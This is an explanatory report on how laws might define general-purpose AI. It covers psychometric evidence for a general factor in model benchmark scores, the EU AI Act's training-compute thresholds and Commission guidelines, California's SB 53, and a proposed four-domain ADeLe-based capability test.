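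The paper also emphasizes that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But if five tests contribute about equally to a common component, removing it produces an average of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone.

### Models are not independent subjects

Factor analysis of people's test scores assumes that the people are a representative sample of some population. AI models are not sampled this way, because developers design each one to improve on the last. Later models do better than early ones on nearly every test, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate in a sample that covers several years. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age.

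*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tested whether progress over time explains the common factor in AI test scores by subtracting the time trend from each benchmark's scores. The largest component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, so progress explains some of the common factor but leaves most of it unexplained.

Many models are also near-copies of one another, because developers often train an existing model a little further and publish it under a new name. A hundred such versions provide hardly more information than the original. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed apparent duplicates until 591 remained. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave very similar results, which is some evidence that near-copies did not create the general factor. But the last filter compared the models' names and sizes, so a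 copy with an unrelated name could get through. Kearns did not remove near-copies, and the leaderboard he used had only 64 architectures among its 4,576 models.

The sample is also not random. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, so two abilities may correlate because models learn both from the same text. Researchers cannot tell from a table of scores whether a correlation comes from the shared text or from a shared mechanism inside the models.

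Kearns argues that the single general factor is an illusion that mostly reflects the size of the models. In his simplest analysis, the number of parameters accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor. He then let parameter count influence the abilities and replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores on a multiple-choice test level off near the guessing rate at the low end and near 100 percent at the high end. With these changes, he found three factors in place of the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance.

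His own results make that conclusion doubtful. When he used the curve without parameter count, he found nearly the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve, not the information about size, seems to have split the dominant factor. His factors could also correlate with one another, so a general factor might still exist above them. When he removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the common factor. Ilić and Gignac's data support this, since parameter count correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, accounting for about 29 percent of its variance.

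### A general factor without a general model

Even if a single factor explained all the variance in test scores, that would not show that any one model is general. If three models scored 5, 10 and 15 percent on each of ten tests, the tests would correlate perfectly, but none of the models could do any of the tasks well.

The word "general" causes part of the confusion. In an earlier paper, Gignac and a co-author proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, which could exist even among very weak systems. Most people, including legislators, use the term for a high level of ability. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the models have intelligence or only many learned skills.

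Aguilera Briones (2026) finds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that leading definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so the same system can pass one and fail another. A statute that relied on a finding of "general intelligence" in language models would have to specify which meaning applies.

### Predicting scores on other tests

A regulator may not care what causes the common factor, as long as the factor predicts results on tests nobody has run. Ruan and colleagues used their components to predict performance on harder tasks from the results of weaker models. According to Kearns, these predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count or training compute.

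Kearns ran a similar trial. He left out one of his 19 tasks, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to work out how those abilities related to the missing task. He then predicted the scores of the top 20 percent and repeated the procedure for every task. The average squared error, on a rescaled version of the scores, was:

- 3.56 when he used only parameter count
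- 1.47 when he used principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done
- 1.16 when he used his own factors.

Both methods that used a model's other test scores predicted its performance better than parameter count did on all 19 tasks. The difference between those two methods was small enough to be due to chance. The best argument for a capability test of limited length is that a model's scores on some tasks predicted its scores on others much better than its size did.

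However, the errors behind these averages varied widely between tasks. With Kearns's factors, the error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for a task called "temporal sequences", which takes several steps of reasoning. The method also needs other models' results on the missing task, so it cannot predict how a new model will do on a test that no other model has taken.

Predictions may also fail for new kinds of model, which are often the ones a law most needs to cover. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the largest component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that work through a problem in many steps before answering. This change is far from established, because the later figure comes from four models and the analysis of 156 models still found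 a single factor.

Some older evidence suggests that training can improve one ability while weakening another. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single overall score would not show such a trade-off.

### Whether human validation carries over

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) argues that psychologists' decades of evidence about what their tests measure in people may not carry over to language models. It cites a study in which three models filled in a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five groups that human answers do. The usual check of whether answers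 to related questions are consistent could still give good results despite these problems.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behaviour.

These failures concern questionnaires about attitudes and personality, in which a respondent can agree with everything. A mathematics problem has a right answer, so the same fault cannot arise in quite the same way. The closest evidence on ability tests is Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to fit CHC categories. This evidence is indirect because they did not give the same set of tests to people.

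Kearns argues more broadly that CHC theory is unlikely to fit language models without distortion. Unlike people, models may have trained on data that contains the test questions, and formulas can predict their scores from their size. He recommends building a theory of AI abilities from AI results. That seems right for any law that names the ability behind a score. A law that only compares results requires less proof. If a model solves more of a set of chemistry problems than trained chemists do, that result holds for those problems whether or not the model solves them in the same way.

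### What a statute can assume about untested abilities

For text tasks that resemble those in the batteries, a statute can reasonably make a modest presumption that a model with high scores would do well on another test. If a model scores two standard deviations above average on one test and scores follow a bell curve, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 gives a best estimate for a second test of about 1.5 standard deviations above average, with a 95 percent range from 0.1 to 2.8 above. Their lowest correlation, 0.35, gives a range from 1.1 below average to 2.5 above. A high score could therefore justify ordering a further test, or a presumption that the developer can rebut with actual results.

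A shared CHC label adds little to that presumption, as HellaSwag shows. A statute that creates a tier for fluid reasoning should list the tests and limit its conclusions to similar tasks.

There is no basis for a presumption about abilities that the test batteries did not cover. Ilić and Gignac did not test memory span, processing speed or spatial ability. The leaderboard that Kearns used stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because, according to its creators, its benchmarks did not assess models' improving ability to reason and to carry out multi-step tasks as agents. Many of Ilić and Gignac's models were also small. Half had fewer than about 7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020.

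Exempting a model because of a low overall score is riskier than covering one because of a high score. If the correlation between two tests is 0.35, a model two standard deviations below average on one could still be above average on the other. A model trained for a single dangerous speciality could also have a low overall score, because its developer may have no reason to make it good at anything else.

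## The EU AI Act: a definition in words, applied by training compute

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its capabilities, but the European Commission applies the definition mainly by counting the arithmetic operations used to train the model. *AI Act* (2025), by European Parliament Research, the parliament's in-house research service, describes the law as regulating such models "according to their capabilities". That description fits the legal text, but in practice companies can usually classify a model without testing it.

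The classification matters most to a model's provider, the company or other body that develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If the model is general-purpose, the provider must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

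### What each phrase of Article 3(63) requires

The definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act. Only some of its phrases call for a judgement about what a model can do.

| Phrase | What someone has to establish | Capability judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI model" | That it is a model and not a complete system | No |
| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | Nothing, because the word "including" makes this an example | No |
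| "displays significant generality" | How broad the model's abilities are | Yes |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | How many tasks it can do, and how well | Yes |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Nothing, because downloads and online access count equally | No |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | That other products can make use of it | Partly |
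| "research, development or prototyping activities" (an exception) | Whether the model is still in use only for these purposes, before release | No |

In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, such as the next word of a sentence from the words before it, so people do not have to label the examples. A model trained another way can still be general-purpose.

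The two phrases about capability depend on the words "significant", "competently", "wide" and "distinct", which the Act does not quantify. The phrase about integration excludes very little. A model that only transcribes speech could be built into a telephone, a subtitling program and a court recorder without becoming more general.

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give some help. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties of their own. Three of them concern this definition:

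- Recital 97 bases the definition on "key functional characteristics", in particular generality and the ability to do many tasks competently. It also sets models apart from systems.
- Recital 98 names a number. Models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "should be considered" to meet both capability requirements.
- Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

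Recital 97 bases the definition of a general-purpose AI model on what the model does, but Recital 98 allows this to be inferred from its size and training. Recital 98 also does not specify how much data is "a large amount", so a developer with a billion-parameter model still could not be sure whether it qualified.

### From a billion parameters to 10²³ operations

The Commission filled that gap in July 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a list of required tasks as infeasible, because these models have too many uses. They set an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

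- the developer used more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of training compute) to train the model
- the model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

Compute combines the two quantities in recital 98. For many language models, the guidelines approximate it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

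A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), since 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 10²³. For a model of that size, 17 trillion tokens is in effect the Commission's figure for "a large amount of data".

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

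The compute threshold and recital 98 can classify the same model differently. The Commission justified the threshold with eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. One of them has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It falls below the threshold even though it has nearly four times the parameters that the recital mentions. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

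Training compute is weak evidence of breadth, because a developer can use any amount of it to train a model for a single task. Most of the evidence of breadth comes from the second part of the criterion, which concerns what the model can generate. The Commission reasons that a model trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes those that generate from text because they can produce so many different things.

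The criterion allows exceptions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose if it has significant generality and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees with them will probably have to argue its case.

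When the guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that amount of compute and another 126 that may have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### Two models with the same compute

Two of the Commission's own examples show how the criterion works and where it stops.

**A general text model.** A developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. The model generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute, so it meets both parts of the criterion. The breadth of the training text is further evidence of generality. The Commission concludes, without using test results, that the model is likely to be general-purpose.

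Another developer uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model specifically to turn speech into text. This model also meets the criterion, because it is over the threshold and generates text. But if transcribing speech is all it can do competently, it is not a general-purpose AI model.

Only a judgement about capability separates the two. That judgement is easy for transcription, which is one task by almost any count. The guidelines treat models that generate speech, music or sound effects the same way. Models for chess or weather forecasting do not even meet the criterion, since they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

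A model trained only on computer code is a harder case. An earlier draft by the Commission's AI Office gave such a model as an example that could fall outside the definition, because it could competently do only "a narrow set of tasks (coding)". The final guidelines omit this example and state that "text" includes code. A coding model may write programs, explain them, find security flaws and translate between programming languages. The guidelines do not specify whether a regulator should count these as one task or four.

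Another example appears to contain a mistake. The guidelines treat a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because it generates images, but the criterion requires generating images from text. The earlier draft covered image generation of any kind, so the reasoning is probably left over from it. Either way, the model is not general-purpose, because sharpening images is a narrow task.

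### Why the threshold rose tenfold

That draft was the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working paper from April 2025. It set the threshold at 10²² FLOP for models that generate text or images. Unless there was evidence to the contrary, a model would be presumed general-purpose above that threshold and not general-purpose below it. By the formula above, a billion-parameter model reaches the threshold after training on only 1.7 trillion tokens.

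Both documents base their figure on the compute developers typically use to train a model of about a billion parameters, but they use different examples of typical models. The examples behind the April figure included several models that academic groups or non-profit organisations had trained purely for research, using less than 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission later removed these because it decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

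The tenfold rise therefore did not come from any new finding about what models can do at 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. It may still be sensible policy, since it spares small developers some paperwork. But a threshold that changes tenfold with the choice of examples is weak evidence of where "significant generality" begins.

The AI Office considered testing models directly, but wrote in April that benchmarks were "still too immature" to be a reliable basis for classification and that potential providers needed a criterion they could easily check. In July, the Commission said in a footnote that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

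### The upper tier

The Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a smaller class. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of open-source models are otherwise exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they lose these exemptions for models in this class.

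A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the Commission should evaluate these with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under the same article, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a hundred times the figure for the lower tier and is set in the Act itself, not just in guidelines.

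A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may learn this before training ends, because developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance.

The presumption is rebuttable, and the provider has to produce the evidence. Suppose that a company plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expects its model to do much worse than the leading ones. According to the European Commission, the procedure would run as follows:

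1. The company notifies the Commission and attaches its arguments, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also recommends describing the model's architecture, training data, expected use of tools and so on.
2. The Commission considers whether the arguments clearly call the presumption into question. It takes into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so this company has a better chance than one at 10²⁶ FLOP.
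3. The company has to comply with the heavier duties while it waits.
4. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

A company cannot rebut the presumption and place its model in the lower tier by citing safety measures. Even if the model refuses dangerous requests, the Commission's view is that the risk remains and the provider must keep managing it.

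The comparison with "the most advanced models" is more troublesome. The Commission expects the bar it sets to rise over time. A model's abilities could therefore count as high-impact one year and not the next because competitors had released better models, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. This relative standard keeps the class small, but it fits poorly with a law about risk.

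The Commission can also decide to place a model in the upper tier, even one below 10²⁵ FLOP, with or without an alert from its Scientific Panel. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in 2026 and that their remit includes model classification. In its decision, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute (or a substitute such as cost or energy use), and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

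Only the fifth criterion concerns capability directly. It covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria concern the model's market reach, including its number of users. The annex sets no thresholds for the capability criterion and assigns no weights to the criteria.

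The Commission has ordered research on that problem. In October 2025 its science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside experts, including *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. A method for identifying these capabilities would help the Commission both designate models and assess rebuttals, since both require comparing a model with the most advanced ones. So far, neither the Act nor the guidelines set a capability score for either tier.

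### No new numbers in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the rules on general-purpose models continued to apply as planned (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10²⁵ figure.

The lower threshold also appears unchanged. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update by the law firm Mayer Brown dated 30 July, gives it as 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, so the update's date of 2026 for them probably does not indicate a new version.

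The upper threshold has faced more pressure to change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, which leaves it a good deal of discretion over when to act. It must make the change by delegated act, which does not need a full legislative procedure.

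### When a modified model becomes a new one

Companies often train an existing model further. The European Commission considers such a company to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as a proxy for this, and the indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

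If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative measure because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

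The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. If the original provider trains the model further, the result counts as the same model, and the provider's duties continue.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third. Another study the Joint Research Centre released, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead.

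The two approaches can give opposite answers. If a company uses a thousandth of the original compute to train away a model's refusals to help with weapons, the compute criterion would not make it a provider, but comparing the model's behaviour before and after would show a large change. A company that uses 40 percent of the original compute to train on more data of the same kind would be a provider under the compute criterion, even if its model behaves much as it did before.

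Behaviour is closer than compute to what the Commission says it cares about, but measuring it requires access to both versions of the model, an agreed set of tests and a decision about how much change is significant. The compute criterion requires only dividing one compute figure by another, which helps a small company that wants to know its legal position before it modifies a model.

### California's higher threshold

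California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also relies on training compute. According to Schwab and colleagues, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Training compute | Effect of passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, lower tier | More than 10²³ | Indicates a general-purpose model, if the type of output also fits |
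| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | Creates a rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| EU guidelines, modified models | More than one third of the original | Indicates that the modifier has become a provider |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Makes a foundation model a frontier model |

The two thresholds are far apart because the laws have different aims. SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", so it needs to cover only the largest models. The lower tier of the EU Act also deals with copyright and information for other businesses, which matter for much smaller models too. The French company Mistral AI falls between the two thresholds. European Parliament Research names its models as examples of general-purpose AI, but by the estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, none reaches the Californian threshold.

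California also makes its compute threshold part of a definition rather than a presumption, so a developer above it has no equivalent of the EU procedure for arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests.

### The case for counting operations

The best argument for using training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a working model. By the time test results exist, the developer may already have released the model, or someone may have stolen it. Forecasts of benchmark results can partly make up for the lack of early tests, but they are much less certain than a planned compute budget.

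Compute is also easy to estimate. A developer knows how many parameters and training tokens it is using, or at least how many chips it has rented and for how long. Capability tests would require many more decisions, including which tests to run and which harness to use. The AI Office called compute "an imperfect proxy" but the best metric available for legal certainty.

Training compute is also fairly hard to dispute. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at similar totals, and a developer cannot reduce the total by telling its model to do badly on a test. The European Commission allows an error of 30 percent in either direction, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be slightly above the 10²⁵ threshold, but very few models will be that close to it.

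A model's compute total depends on which operations count. For the lower tier, developers include only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the upper tier, they must also include other work that improves its capabilities, such as generating non-public training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating data that is already public. These rules are reasonable, but they leave room for a developer near a threshold to dispute what counts.

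### What the count misses

The Act's drafters expected better training methods to reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Recital 111 calls for adjusting the upper threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and for supplementing it with benchmarks. As long as the threshold stays fixed, increasingly capable models can fall below it.

Developers are also spending more on training, so more models exceed the threshold. Many of them will not be among the most advanced when they are released. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for ordinary models and too high for unusually efficient ones, and changing it corrects only one of these errors. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude the ordinary models between the old and new thresholds, but also any unusually efficient model in that range.

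Distillation is a more specific weakness. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent" model, so the student acquires some of the parent's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into training the parent. Suppose that:

- training the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- generating the student's training text took 10²⁴ FLOP
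- training the student took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The student's total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the upper threshold, even if it is nearly as capable as its parent. If the developer had instead trained the parent's parameters further, the full 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted. The guidelines may exclude the parent's training compute because a developer often cannot know how much went into another company's model, but the exclusion also covers parents that the developer trained itself. The Commission could still designate the student under Annex XIII if it noticed the model and had evidence of its capabilities.

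Training compute also leaves out the operations that a model performs when people use it. Some models work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and allowing more steps can produce better answers without further training. The same model might fail a hard problem in a few seconds but solve it in an hour. Access to tools can also improve a model's answers without further training. The Commission partly recognises this by advising providers who contest the presumption to describe the tools they expect their model to use.

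Some of these objections are stronger at the higher tier. At 10²³ FLOP, a mistake usually means some unnecessary documentation or a missing copyright policy, so a rough rule that is easy to apply is easier to defend. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a mistake can leave a dangerous model exempt from mandatory risk assessment. Kearns found that a model's results on other tests predict its score on a given test better than its size does, which also favours looking beyond compute at this tier.

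The Commission has said it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies can assess relatively easily. One candidate is a test of the model's abilities in four cognitive domains.

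## A four-domain capability test proposed for the EU definition

A capability test could replace or supplement training compute in the EU definition, but someone would have to decide which abilities to test and how well a model must do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a model in four cognitive domains, combining the scores, and calling the model general-purpose if the result reaches a threshold.

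The test comes from one of the six external studies from the Joint Research Centre, which expects them to inform further regulatory work. The AI Office commented on a draft, but the editors warn readers not to treat any of the recommendations as the European Commission's view. The Commission's guidelines still rely on compute.

Burden and colleagues wanted a test that follows the Act's wording, gives a clear result, is hard to manipulate and stays relevant for about two years. They tried several thresholds but left the choice to the authorities.

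Burden and colleagues count domains rather than tasks, which avoids having to decide what counts as one task. A domain is an ability that some kinds of task require and others do not. They assume that a model consistently competent across enough domains can do a wide range of tasks. Before any testing, they would exclude models that cannot take instructions for different tasks, such as the Commission's example of a speech-transcription model.

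### From fourteen abilities to four domains

Burden and colleagues use CHC theory only as an inspiration. They draw directly on a list of 14 abilities from Tolan and colleagues' 2021 study of AI's effect on occupations. The list expands on CHC theory and includes abilities that intelligence tests usually leave out, such as planning and navigation.

From the 14, Burden and colleagues chose four:

- **Attention and search:** finding the relevant information in a stream of data
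- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding language and expressing ideas in it
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and drawing conclusions from rules.

They limited the test to four domains to reduce the burden on testers, and they accept that a different selection may be defensible. They explain that they left out sensorimotor interaction because many demanding mental tasks do not need it, but they give no separate reasons for omitting the other nine. They suggest that some omitted abilities might emerge to a limited extent from the chosen four.

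There may also be a practical reason, since Burden and colleagues measure abilities with a procedure called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which has scales for only seven of the 14.

| Abilities on the list of 14 | In the four-domain test? | ADeLe scale available? |
|---|---|---|
| The four domains above | Yes | Yes |
| Mind modelling and social interaction; metacognition; navigation | No | Yes |
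| Planning; memory; communication; emotion and self-control; visual processing; auditory processing; sensorimotor interaction | No | No |

Planning is the most serious omission. Much useful work, such as organising a conference, consists of many steps that depend on one another, and a model can answer single questions well yet fail at a task that takes a hundred steps. Burden and colleagues reply that benchmarks already show whether a model can use its abilities to achieve a goal. But the benchmarks they used consist of text questions, with no tools and hardly any interaction, so they are poor evidence of planning ability.

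The case for including memory is weaker, because the human concept may not apply well to AI. ADeLe's developers consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI systems. Social interaction does have a scale, but only about 300 of the test questions help to measure it.

How much these gaps matter depends on the law. The EU's lower tier mainly involves paperwork, and a model that reasons and writes well probably belongs there even if it misreads people's motives. A law on manipulation or autonomous agents would need to test for the missing abilities.

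The test also leaves out knowledge, which is a broad ability in CHC theory and has five scales in ADeLe. A model with strong reasoning but little knowledge of medicine, law or history is less useful across a wide range of tasks than one would expect from its four scores.

### How ADeLe measures an ability

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, which describes each test question by the abilities it demands and then works out how much demand a model can handle. The procedure has four steps before prediction.

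1. **Rate each question.** A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, following written descriptions with three examples for each level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might be level 4 in social cognition but 0 in quantitative reasoning.
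2. **Give the questions to the model under test.** The full battery has 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks.
3. **Discard questions that another ability dominates.** To measure logical reasoning at level 3, the evaluator drops every question that demands more than level 3 of anything else. A model that fails a dropped question may have failed for lack of chemistry, for instance.
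4. **Plot success against demand.** The evaluator fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level and finds where it crosses 50 percent. The level at that point is the model's ability.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and its knowledge of natural science. Only about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions remained after the third step. The curve crossed 50 percent at level 4.3, so the model has an even chance of correctly answering a question that requires that level of natural science knowledge and no other ability above that level. Its chance of success falls as questions get harder.

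On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school, level 4 to undergraduate study, and level 5 to graduate study or beyond, according to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab.

An ability score is more stable than a percentage of correct answers. Llama answered 62 percent of the remaining science questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, that figure would drop below 40 percent, but Llama's ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Unlike the factors from factor analysis, the score also does not depend on which other models the evaluator tests, so a developer's legal position would not change just because a competitor released a better model.

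Five people rated a sample of questions to check GPT-4o's ratings. Their initial ratings agreed reasonably well, and they then settled on a joint rating for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the joint ratings at 0.86 on average. This supports using a language model as a rater, but a statute would still have to name the rater, because a replacement that rated the same questions half a level higher would raise every model's measured ability by about the same amount, even if the models' answers didn't change.

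The third step does not fully isolate an ability. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and only 1 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail a question at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because it lacks the scientific facts. Yet the procedure counts the failure against its ability in formal sciences, and drops the question when measuring its ability in natural sciences.

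Two of the four domains also overlap, because questions in the battery that demand a lot of abstraction usually demand a lot of logical reasoning too. The two scores therefore depend partly on the same answers, so high scores in both are weaker evidence of breadth than high scores in two unrelated abilities would be.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Performance on tasks outside the test matters for a law, so the scales are more useful if they help to predict it. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 models. The predictor takes a question's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly.

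They report accuracy as AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages, which give more weight to stronger models, were:

- 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks
- 0.81 for tasks the predictor had not seen
- 0.75 for whole benchmarks it had not seen.

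A large language model trained specially to predict success from the wording of the questions also reached 0.84, but only 0.79 on new tasks. It took 300 hours of computing for each model, while the predictor based on ratings took four seconds once the ratings existed.

The decline to 0.75 matters most to regulators, who are usually concerned with unfamiliar work. It was steepest for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the test battery, which has few very hard questions and does not cover every combination of demands.

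Other accounts of ADeLe give higher figures. Burden and colleagues write that it "routinely" achieved 0.85 or more, but it did so for only five of the 15 models, even on familiar tasks. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the method, reports about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in its summary, *ADeLe*. The 2025 preprint gives AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, which are not percentages of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the battery correctly, so predicting success every time would be right 71 percent of the time.

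These results support ADeLe's scales as a whole, not the choice of four domains, because the predictor used ratings on all 18.

### Calibrating the scale against people

ADeLe can place a model at level 3.9 in reasoning, but it does not specify which level counts as "competently". Burden and colleagues propose to settle this by human norming, which ties each level to the share of people who can answer questions at that level.

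The proposed test does not use a simple comparison with average human accuracy, because that would ignore how widely people differ. Suppose everyone scores about 50 percent on one test, while scores on another are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The average is 50 percent on both. A model that scores 40 percent on each would be worse than almost everyone on the first test but better than 40 percent of people on the second.

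On the proposed scale, one person in 10ˡ can answer a question at level *l*, so one in ten people would succeed at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3, and one in 100,000 at level 5. Researchers could recruit participants online and calibrate a few hundred questions per domain. Several dozen answers per question would be enough to calibrate the easier levels.

The upper end is much harder to measure. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, a trial with 100,000 participants would produce one correct answer on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that it would produce none. Burden and colleagues suggest three ways around this:

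- Fit a curve to people's results at moderate levels and extend it upwards. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data.
- Have a language model pick out the hardest questions, and give only those to experts.
- Recruit people who are likely to succeed. This can confirm that somebody can solve a question, but not how rare such people are.

Researchers would also have to decide which people to test. Hardly any adults in a random sample could answer a question about organic synthesis, but many chemists could, so the question would get a very high level if tested on the general public and a low one if tested on chemists. Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants by education or expertise, depending on the domain, but then level 3 in one domain may not mean the same as level 3 in another.

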